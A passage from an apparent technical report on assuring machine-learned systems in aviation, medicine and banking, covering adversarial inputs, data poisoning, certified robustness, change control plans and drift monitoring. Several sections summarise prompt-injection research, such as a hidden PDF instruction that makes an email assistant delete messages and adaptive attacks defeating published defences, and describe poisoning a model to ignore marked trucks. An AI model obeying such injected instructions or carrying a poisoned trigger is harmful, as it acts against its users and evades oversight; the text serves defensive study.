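Aviation authorities keep more control. In the EU, an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, but EASA must approve major ones. After changing level A software, engineers must identify the affected requirements, code and tests and repeat the DO-178C work for them. If a weakness is dangerous enough, the authority can order airlines to act immediately. The quickest protection is often to disconnect something, such as a wireless link for maintenance data, until the permanent repair is ready.

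DORA leaves the decision to the bank. Detailed rules under the Act require banks to run automated vulnerability scans at least weekly on systems that support critical functions. Banks must also test changes before using them and have a procedure for emergency changes. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show why a bank needs such controls even when no regulator has to approve the change.

Designers can reduce the conflict by separating the parts that need frequent security updates from the safety-critical parts. If an aircraft's firewall runs on its own computer, the manufacturer can update it without changing the flight controls, and then has to show only that a faulty firewall cannot disturb them. A learned model is harder to divide, because fixing one weakness may require retraining the whole model.

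## Can a machine-learned model be shown to resist attack?

Engineers can show that a learned model resists some narrowly defined attacks. They can prove that a classifier's answer will not change if an attacker alters a picture very slightly, and they can report that a particular team of attackers failed to mislead it. Neither result rules out a different attack. A stronger claim usually has to be about the system around the model, which engineers can design to limit the harm from a wrong output.

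### Altered inputs, poisoned data and hidden instructions

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. An attacker can use the same calculation in reverse, by leaving the parameters alone and adjusting the picture to increase the error:

choose the change δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with δ no larger than ε

Here x is the picture, y is the correct answer, L is the error score and ε is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make, which is often too small for a person to notice.

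Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose the clinic's retina classifier calculates its score z as a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by one brightness step out of 255, in the direction that raises z, adds 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9, to the score. This moves a score of −5, which meant 99.3% confidence in "healthy", to 0.9, or 71% confidence in "diseased". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move z by only about 0.015. Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness, and random noise is a poor test for it.

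Poisoning happens before or during training. An attacker who can add or relabel training pictures may be able to make the model learn a chosen mistake, such as ignoring any truck that carries a certain sign. The model can still pass its accuracy test, because the test pictures don't contain the sign. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites research showing that attackers could realistically poison data that developers collect from the web. It also cites defences that put a proven limit on the damage from a fixed amount of corrupted data. One way is to divide the training pictures among 100 models and let the models vote. Each poisoned picture can affect only one model, so if 70 models vote "truck" and 30 vote "clear", an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned pictures to produce a tie. But each model then learns from only 1% of the data.

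A model that follows written requests can also be made to follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads, an attack called prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online PDF with concealed text that causes an email assistant to delete its user's messages. Such attacks are possible because the user's request and the document's contents reach the model in the same form. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that models built this way cannot prevent prompt injection completely. Even if the proof is right, developers may still be able to make successful attacks rare.

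### Why correcting one case is not enough

A programmer can remove a fault in code by correcting the faulty line. Engineers can retrain a classifier until it gets one altered picture right, but the attacker can then look for another. The attacker needs only one that fools the classifier, and raising or lowering each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by one step gives about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures.

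Training on a large collection of known attacks has the same limitation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks the researchers adapted to the model succeeded 96% of the time.

Developers get better results if they generate fresh attacks throughout training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked an image classifier trained this way, and it still classified 47% of the altered pictures correctly. An ordinary classifier was right on 95% of unaltered pictures from the same collection. The training also gives only limited protection against types of change it did not include.

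### Defences that passed their developers' tests

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The team defeated six completely and a seventh partly. These seven made it harder to calculate how to change a picture to fool the classifier, but such changes still existed. Once the team approximated the calculation, six of the seven classified no more than 9% of the altered pictures correctly.

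Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all of them did this, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many developers had reused an attack that worked on someone else's defence without redesigning it for their own, but no single method would have defeated all 13.

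The same thing then happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get around a model's safety rules. Most of the developers had reported that attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% against PIGuard, a detector. In a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while people in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that another team defeated all eight prompt-injection defences it tested in 2025, with success rates above 50%.

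*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for AI agents that click and type on websites for a user. It covered 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive the page's code. The simulated attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to improve each misleading page. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent.

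The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several known defences on a small language model. Averaged across the defences, the success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

Newer models can also be much harder to mislead. In 100 scenarios, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make models take an action unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in only one scenario, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon in 66. However, Argon's result depended heavily on which model ran the attack and how many attempts the attacker had.

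| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66 of 100 |

A developer who tested only with the weaker attackers would have reported perfect resistance. These results do not measure the risk in an actual product, because the researchers switched off Google's protections outside the model. The unrelated actions were also mostly harmless, and a model might refuse an obviously dangerous action more often.

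### What a passed test shows

As with a penetration test, a failed attack on a model shows only that those attackers did not succeed. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. Nasr and colleagues concluded that failing to break a defence does not prove that it works, so testers should try as hard as they can to break it.

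The number of attempts matters because attackers learn from failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have recorded no serious failure. Applied to those 200 rounds, the 3/n bound would put the attacker's chance of success below 1.5% per round, but the bound assumes independent trials, and here each round built on the earlier ones.

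The studies by Athalye, Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues in 2018, 2020 and 2025 covered 34 defences, and 32 failed at least partly. The researchers did not choose these defences at random, so the failure rate among all defences may be lower. Still, a regulator has little reason to trust a new defence if they know only that it passed its developer's own tests.

A defence that skilled attackers can defeat may still be worth using. Nasr and colleagues noted that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks. But skilled attacks are becoming easier to carry out. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In Carlini, Rando and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), one AI agent broke 13% of real published defences without help, and a stronger model broke 21%. By late 2026, Kurakin and colleagues were running attacks with 16 cooperating agents. Expert ratings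 of attack difficulty, like those in the Common Criteria, may therefore soon be out of date.

### Randomised smoothing

For very small changes to an input, a mathematical proof can replace the search for successful attacks. Formal verifiers can produce such proofs for small networks like those in ACAS Xu. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) described a method that works for classifiers of any size.

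A program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. No change smaller than the radius R can then alter the result of the vote:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

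Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius is a Euclidean distance, which means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01:

R = 0.25 × [2.326 − (−2.326)] ≈ 1.16

The proof works because changing a picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the probability of the original answer falls from 99% to Φ(2.326 − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In that case, the original answer still gets 88% of the votes at d = 0.58 and loses its majority at d = 1.16.

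The program has to estimate p_A from a sample of votes. By the 3/n bound, if about 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Doubling the radius without adding more noise would require a p_A of about 0.999998, which would take about 1.8 million copies to show. Engineers therefore usually add more noise, but this makes the pictures harder to classify.

#### What the certificate costs

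Cohen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Noise σ | Unaltered pictures classified correctly | Pictures classified correctly, with a certificate at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The ordinary ImageNet classifier that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 was right on 78% of unaltered pictures.

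Researchers have since improved the method. One approach uses a second model to remove most of the noise before the picture is classified. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reported better certified results on ImageNet by training the classifier to cope with that model's mistakes. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose a different amount of noise for each picture, which improved ImageNet results by 9% to 17% in relative terms but needs about 60% more computing than standard smoothing. A relative gain of 17% would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to about 47%, so the loss of accuracy remains large.

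*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81% at a radius of 3.0, where the best earlier method reached 29%. However, these results are for tiny pictures and rely on an approximation of the classifier. The radius limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes to a picture, so a radius of 3.0 allows an average change of only a quarter of a brightness step across the picture's 3,072 numbers.

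#### What the certificate leaves out

A Euclidean radius of 1.16 is also small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in the retina picture, it lets each change by about three-quarters of a brightness step. Suppose the patterned tarpaulin from the runway example covers 1,000 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by 0.3. The distance is then 0.3 × √3,000, or about 16, which is about 14 times the certified radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see.

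The certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can have one. A model trained on poisoned pictures could give the attacker's chosen answer with a valid certificate. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" that defeats certified defences by making changes that are larger than the certified radius but still look natural. The classifier then gives a wrong answer that has its own certificate.

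### Limiting what a misled model can cause

Engineers can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and restrict what that output can do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to AI assistants that write software. A separate program checks every action the assistant proposes and allows it only if the assistant has permission. Hidden text in a file may still cause the model to request a deletion, but the program blocks the request if the assistant has no permission to delete.

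The attacker can still misuse permissions that the assistant does have. For example, an assistant that is allowed to read a customer list and send email could send the list to a stranger. Designers can restrict what information the assistant may send to whom, but every restriction may also block legitimate work.

Early evidence for this approach is encouraging. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked the output, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. But according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody yet knows whether limits on an agent's actions would withstand a strong attack designed for them. The paper proposes a protocol to test this, in which the attacker knows the rules that the limits enforce.

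These limits make a system less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which separates the user's instructions from untrusted data and controls where the data can go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents on 97 tasks and 1,000 adversarial prompts, and found that training agents to resist attack also made them less competent, and in some cases less secure than agents without the training.

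### A vision-based landing aid

Suppose a camera system estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway and guides it down. An attacker might place false markings or lights on the ground, which would alter the picture far more than a smoothing certificate allows. Most certificates also apply to systems that output categories, whereas this one outputs a position. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies numerical outputs. Its method kept 95% of answers within 10° of the correct angle, but only for changes up to a radius of 0.15 pixels. One kilometre from a runway, a 10° error in direction would put an aircraft about 176 metres to one side.

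Limiting the consequences is more promising. Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide and the aircraft's main wheels are 4 metres either side of its centre, so that a wheel leaves the runway if the aircraft is more than 18.5 metres off the centreline. A monitor could abandon the landing whenever the camera's estimate differs from satellite positioning by more than 10 metres. Even an attacker with complete control of the camera picture could then cause an undetected error of at most 10 metres, plus any error in the satellite position. As with the taxiway monitor, this limit holds however the camera system was misled.

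The monitor leads to more abandoned landings, including some that an attacker causes deliberately. It also fails if the attacker falsifies the satellite signals at the same time. Designers could add a third estimate from motion sensors inside the aircraft, which do not use outside signals.

Aviation's current evidence would probably not reveal the false markings, because the airworthiness security process covers electronic interference and the accuracy tests use pictures of ordinary runways. ED-324 leaves out information security, and EUROCAE's separate report on that subject is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Poisoning could also go unnoticed. EASA requires records of where each picture came from, which help developers trace a bad picture after they find it, but a poisoned picture from a trusted supplier may have records that look normal.

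### A diagnostic image reader

An attacker might try to change a retina classifier's result by altering the image file between the camera and the classifier. Smoothing would protect against very small alterations, but noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range could hide the tiny spots that are an early sign of disease. An attacker who can alter the file can also replace it with another patient's picture, which no certificate prevents. Having the camera digitally sign each file would block both attacks, unless the attacker controls the camera.

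The clinic can limit the harm by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the patients whom the classifier clears. This works better against a widespread attack than a targeted one. If specialists check 5% of those patients and an attacker has changed 100 of their results, the sample has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one changed result. If the attacker has changed only one, the chance is 5%.

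Some newer diagnostic systems use language models to write reports, which exposes them to hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers put small or faint instructions into medical images. A retina classifier that can only output "disease" or "no disease" has an advantage here because it doesn't follow written instructions.

A clinical trial such as the one for IDx-DR would not reveal any of these attacks, because the trial's pictures come straight from the camera. The penetration test that FDA recommends might reveal a way to alter files, but a tester could complete it without attacking the classifier itself. FDA's draft guidance on AI devices lists data poisoning and misleading inputs as threats, but a manufacturer would still have to choose how strong an attacker to test against.

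### A fraud detector

A bank's fraud detector scores each payment and blocks the suspicious ones. Smoothing helps little here, because a criminal can completely change a payment's amount, time and recipient, so there is no natural radius to certify. The criminal also learns from every payment that the bank accepts or refuses. A gang that makes ten attempts a day from each of 1,000 accounts gets 10,000 daily attempts, compared with 320 per scenario in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment.

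Criminals can also poison the detector if the bank regularly retrains it on recent payments. Unreported fraud enters the training data as legitimate, and the next version may be more likely to accept similar payments.

Payment limits cap losses even if the detector misses everything. If each of the gang's 1,000 accounts can send no more than $500 a day to new recipients, the gang can steal at most $500,000 a day. A limit of $100 would reduce this to $100,000. But if 3% of the bank's million honest customers want to send more than $100 to a new recipient on a given day, 30,000 would need an extra check.

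Testing a bank's fraud detector on past fraud would miss a method that criminals discovered yesterday. Suppose the detector catches 95% of known fraud but none of the payments that use the new method, which at first make up 1% of all fraud. The overall detection rate falls only to about 94%, and the bank may not notice even that drop until victims report their losses. The threat-led tests that EU authorities require of large banks normally happen only every three years, and the testers may get into the payment system without trying to mislead the detector. A bank could get more current evidence from a small team that tries to get test payments past the detector every day and records how many attempts each success takes.

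## Does the demonstration still hold after the model or its surroundings change?

A demonstration covers one version of a model, used as its developers assumed and in the conditions they sampled. When any of these changes, part of the evidence no longer applies. Regulators deal mostly with changes to the model, because the manufacturer makes them and knows when they happen. Changes in the surroundings are harder to manage, because nobody announces them and their effects may take more than a year to show up in the results.

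### Which evidence each change undermines

| Change | Example at the clinic | What no longer holds | Would repeating the original test help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer updates the model | Retraining on 20,000 new photographs | Results measured on the old version | Yes, if the test photographs are still independent of the training |
| The world shifts | A new camera, or younger patients | The resemblance between the test photographs and the clinic's own | No, a frozen model gives the same answers as before |
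| People use the model differently | Doctors stop looking at photographs that the classifier has cleared | Assumptions about what happens after each answer | No, the classifier's accuracy is the same |

A shift in the patient population can matter even if sensitivity and specificity stay constant. At the accuracy measured in the IDx-DR trial, about 51% of positive results are correct at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. If the clinic starts screening younger people, of whom 3% have it, only about 22% of positive results will be correct.

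A change in use is the easiest to miss because the technical measures stay the same. If the clinic's safety argument assumed that a doctor looks at every photograph, it fails once doctors stop doing so. The Federal Reserve and its partners recommend that banks review their existing controls and consider further analysis before extending a model beyond its original purpose.

### Freezing, adjusting and re-approving

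Aviation authorities avoid most of the problem with updates by starting with frozen models. After changing conventional software, engineers do an impact analysis to find what they must recheck. For the spoiler program, that might be one decision and four tests. Retraining affects the whole network, so engineers must retest all of it. They can usually keep the hazard assessment and the description of the operating conditions.

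Freezing a model doesn't stop its surroundings from changing. If airports buy a new type of electric tug that looks unlike anything in the training pictures, a frozen runway classifier will keep missing it until someone retrains the model.

EU device makers often freeze their models for a different reason. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Because of the cost, the paper adds, many manufacturers sell static models, even though these gradually become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. The AI Act exempts changes that the provider defined during the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The proposed revision of EU device law would add a similar exemption.

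Banks have the most freedom to respond when a model deteriorates. A US bank can recalibrate the model, redevelop it or apply an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. If a credit model forecasts defaults of 2% and recent loans are defaulting at 3%, the bank can multiply the forecasts by 1.5 the next day and spend six months building a better model. The overlay corrects the average forecast but not the ranking of borrowers by risk, so the bank may still be lending to the wrong people.

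### What a predetermined change control plan contains

In December 2022, Congress gave US medical device manufacturers a way to have future changes authorised in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes and explains how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. FDA published guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The later version covers all three US authorisation routes and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

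Both versions describe a plan in three parts. The details below come from the 2024 text.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. For the retina classifier, these might include yearly retraining on new photographs and support for a second camera. The description also states how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every clinic will get the same version. FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

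The modification protocol sets out the method for each change:

- how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and keep the test data separate
- what it will retrain, and what will trigger the retraining
- which tests the new version must pass, with the pass marks fixed in advance
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the result.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

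Fixing the pass marks early is the plan's main strength, because the manufacturer cannot lower them after seeing the results. Innolitics' *PCCPs* (2026) gives the example of Natural Cycles, a contraceptive app that estimates fertile days from body temperature. The company's plan allows it to add a new wearable thermometer if the lower confidence limit for the share of ovulations detected is at least 85.5%.

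FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original limits the gradual decline that a relative floor allows. In the earlier example, sensitivity fell from 87% to 78% in steps of three percentage points. Allowing a drop of at most three points from the original would have stopped the fall at 84%.

The plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA will consider automatic updates, so a continually learning device is possible in principle, but the agency regards such updates as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance sets no thresholds for language models that judge whether an update is good enough.

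A manufacturer that departs from its plan may need a new submission even if the new version works well. In one of FDA's examples, this happens because a manufacturer retraining software that recommends ventilator settings has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal.

### Fibresolve: an update under a plan

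Fibresolve, from the Californian company IMVARIA, examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA (2025) lists a clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on 7 November 2025, about four months after it received the application. PCCP stands for predetermined change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, instead describes the plan as part of the device's original authorisation.

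The first version used only the scan. The second adds another network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to the first version if those details are missing. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

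The plan required evidence that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the update passed by a wide margin. According to the published counts, the two versions disagreed on only 10 patients, and the new version was right about eight of them. This is good evidence that the update did little harm in these patients, but weak evidence that it helped.

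The 10-point allowance is generous for a device that originally detected 41% of cases. A version that detected 31% would miss about a quarter of the patients the original found.

The test also shows almost nothing about changes in the world. The 300 cases come from collections that hospitals and trials assembled between 2005 and 2018, and IMVARIA trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one. In its guidance, FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results represent current patients and care. Testing both versions on the same old cases is the most precise way to compare them, but it cannot show how either performs on patients scanned in 2026.

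### How much performance has fallen in practice

Fibresolve's first version detected different shares of cases in different groups of patients, although the model and its threshold stayed the same. It detected 67% of cases in the developers' own validation data, but 41% in the 300 patients and 55% among the 137 with the thin-slice scans it is meant for. This isn't a decline over time, but a hospital that relied on the 67% figure would likewise find that the model detected fewer cases than expected.

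An older study found a similar gap in a model that many US hospitals already used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Part of the gap may reflect different definitions of sepsis.

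The same hospital switched the model off in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the model began to raise spurious alerts, according to Finlayson and colleagues' *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models from the records of US veterans' hospitals and tested each on data from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients well by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem, because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients.

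US unemployment rose to nearly 15% in April 2020, and a credit model built on earlier recessions would have forecast a sharp rise in defaults, but government payments and payment holidays prevented much of it. Congress also required lenders that granted a payment holiday to keep reporting the loan as up to date if it had been up to date before, so credit records showed less about which borrowers were in difficulty. In a Bank of England survey that year, about a third of banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, though this was the banks' own judgement and not a measurement.

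### How long it takes to notice

Suppose the sensitivity of the clinic's classifier falls from 90% to 85%. Distinguishing 85% from 90% takes roughly 360 patients with the disease, according to the sample-size calculation for trials. At 20 confirmed cases a month, reaching that number takes 18 months, during which the classifier misses about 18 more patients than it would have at 90%.

Even this assumes that specialists also examine the people the classifier clears. If they examine only those it refers, they won't find the cases it misses, and its sensitivity will always appear to be 100%.

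A larger drop, from 90% to 70%, takes only about 24 cases to establish, or a little over a month. Pooling data also helps, because 100 similar clinics would together confirm 360 cases in less than a week. But the pooled figure would hide a local problem. If sensitivity fell by five points at one clinic, perhaps because of a badly adjusted camera, the average would fall by only 0.05 points.

The clinic could check the figures every month instead of waiting, but then it would need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. If each monthly check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%.

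Frequent updates make the delay worse. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier every six months, this clinic will have only 120 confirmed cases for each version before the next replaces it. A model that learns continually may never stay the same long enough to be evaluated. Monitoring then measures the updating process over time, and good average performance by past versions is only indirect evidence about the current one.

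### What input statistics can show

The clinic can examine incoming photographs long before it knows the right answers. Banks have a simple measure for this, the population stability index. It divides an input into bands and compares the share of cases in each band when developers built the model (e) with the share now (a):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Suppose 80% of the training photographs came from camera A and 20% from camera B, but the clinic's photographs now come equally from both:

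PSI = (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.42

By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift. The clinic could detect the shift from a few hundred photographs, within days or weeks instead of 18 months.

However, the index shows only that the inputs have changed. The classifier may work equally well with both cameras. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested detectors on chest X-rays taken around the time Covid-19 arrived and found that a model's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had drifted. Input drift is also a poor guide to performance, so an alarm about inputs does not measure harm, but it is a reason to collect confirmed answers quickly.

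Input statistics can also stay flat while a model fails. If a large local employer plans to close, next year's loan applicants may have the same incomes, debts and payment histories as this year's, yet twice as many may default. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed, and nobody can detect that from the inputs alone. A rare group can also be too small to affect the statistics noticeably. If 1% of photographs come from patients with an unusual lens implant, the classifier could be wrong about all of them without a visible change in the index.

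### When the model changes its own results

A model that influences treatment also influences the outcomes by which people judge it. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags 80 of them, along with 90 others. Doctors treat everyone flagged, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 cases. The records now show 60 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 40:

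apparent sensitivity = 40/60 ≈ 67%, although the true figure is 80%

The 40 patients the model helped save appear in the records as false alarms. If the treatment had prevented all 80 cases, the only recorded sepsis would be the 20 cases the model missed, and its apparent sensitivity would be zero.

Retraining on such records makes the problem worse, because the new version learns that the warning signs are often harmless. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with data from about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. With sensitivity held at 90%, models that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of their specificity after a single retraining. The size of the loss depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well their treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both.

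Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a bank charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky, the higher repayments may push some of them into default, and the forecast then comes true partly because the bank acted on it. Doctors could produce the same effect by withdrawing treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly.

A diagnostic classifier is easier to check after deployment than a forecasting model, because later treatment cannot change whether disease was present at the time of the diagnosis. A specialist can establish that by examining the eye on the same day. With a forecasting model, doctors may respond to an alert by treating the patient, which can change the outcome the model predicted. The hospital can record what doctors did after each alert, but it then has to estimate what would have happened without the alert. Withholding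 alerts for a random sample of patients would give a direct comparison, but few hospitals would knowingly withhold a warning that might save a life.

Before switching a model on, a hospital can run it silently, scoring patients without showing anyone the scores. This lets the hospital measure the model's accuracy on its own patients without affecting their treatment. Michigan Medicine had about eight sepsis cases a day during the period that Wong and colleagues studied, so a silent trial there could have collected 360 cases in about six weeks.

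### Can monitoring replace proof before use?

Monitoring works best as a substitute for a demonstration when errors appear quickly and someone can remedy the harm, as with a bank's model of trading losses. The retina classifier meets neither condition, and the first sign of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft system would be a crash.

US bank supervisors accept that an urgent need may justify using a model before validating it. They advise the bank to understand the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Restricting use is the more dependable protection because it reduces harm from the first day, whereas monitoring helps only after enough errors have accumulated.

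The opposite policy, relying on proof before use and never checking again, is no safer. The sepsis model was less accurate in Michigan than reported, and the pandemic changed conditions there within months. A trial before sale shows that a device can work, but only later results from the places that use it can show that it still does.

A change control plan lets a manufacturer act on those results but does not produce them. FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices as they make changes, and gives data drift as an example of a trigger for retraining. For the most part, the manufacturer proposes how much monitoring a plan includes and FDA decides whether to accept it. If a plan for the retina classifier relied only on input statistics and complaints, the manufacturer could have permission to correct a fall in sensitivity without knowing that one had happened.

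## What can be shown about generative models and agents?

Developers can measure how often a generative model makes particular mistakes on a sample of cases, and they can restrict what an agent can do, but they have no accepted way to conclude from this that the system is safe, secure or good enough in general. A generative model produces open-ended output such as text. An agent uses such a model to plan a task and carry it out in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a hospital's ordering system.

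### What counts as an error in a drafted report?

Companies are already developing tools that examine a chest X-ray and draft the report, which a radiologist then edits and signs. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA gave two of them, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, "breakthrough" status in 2026. The status helps a company through development and review but does not allow it to sell the product.

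Unlike the retina classifier's output, which could only be right or wrong, a drafted report can be wrong in many ways, some of which matter far more than others.

| Error in the draft | Possible consequence | How the radiologist could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a collapsed lung | Emergency treatment comes too late | Find it on the X-ray without a prompt |
| Describes a nodule that is not there | An unnecessary CT scan | Look at the place the draft names |
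| Puts fluid around the left lung instead of the right | A procedure on the wrong side | Compare the draft with the X-ray |
| Says a shadow has grown since an earlier X-ray that never existed | A false alarm about cancer | Check the patient's records |
| Uses clumsy wording | None | Read the sentence |

If a draft report makes ten statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of drafts contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The manufacturer could accurately advertise that 99% of statements are correct or that about 90% of drafts are. Neither figure counts omissions, such as a collapsed lung that the draft fails to mention, because an omission is not one of the ten statements. The manufacturer therefore has to decide before the test which errors count, and set a separate limit for the serious ones.

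A limit of zero errors would exclude radiologists too. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2024), Tanno and colleagues asked experts to compare reports by an AI model with reports by radiologists. For one group of hospital patients and outpatients, both reports contained a clinically significant error in 24.8% of cases, only the AI report did in 22.8%, and only the radiologist's report did in 14.0%. In total, about 48% of the AI reports and 39% of the radiologists' reports contained such an error. The model is now old, but the radiologists' error rate shows that the results depend heavily on how the experts define a significant error.

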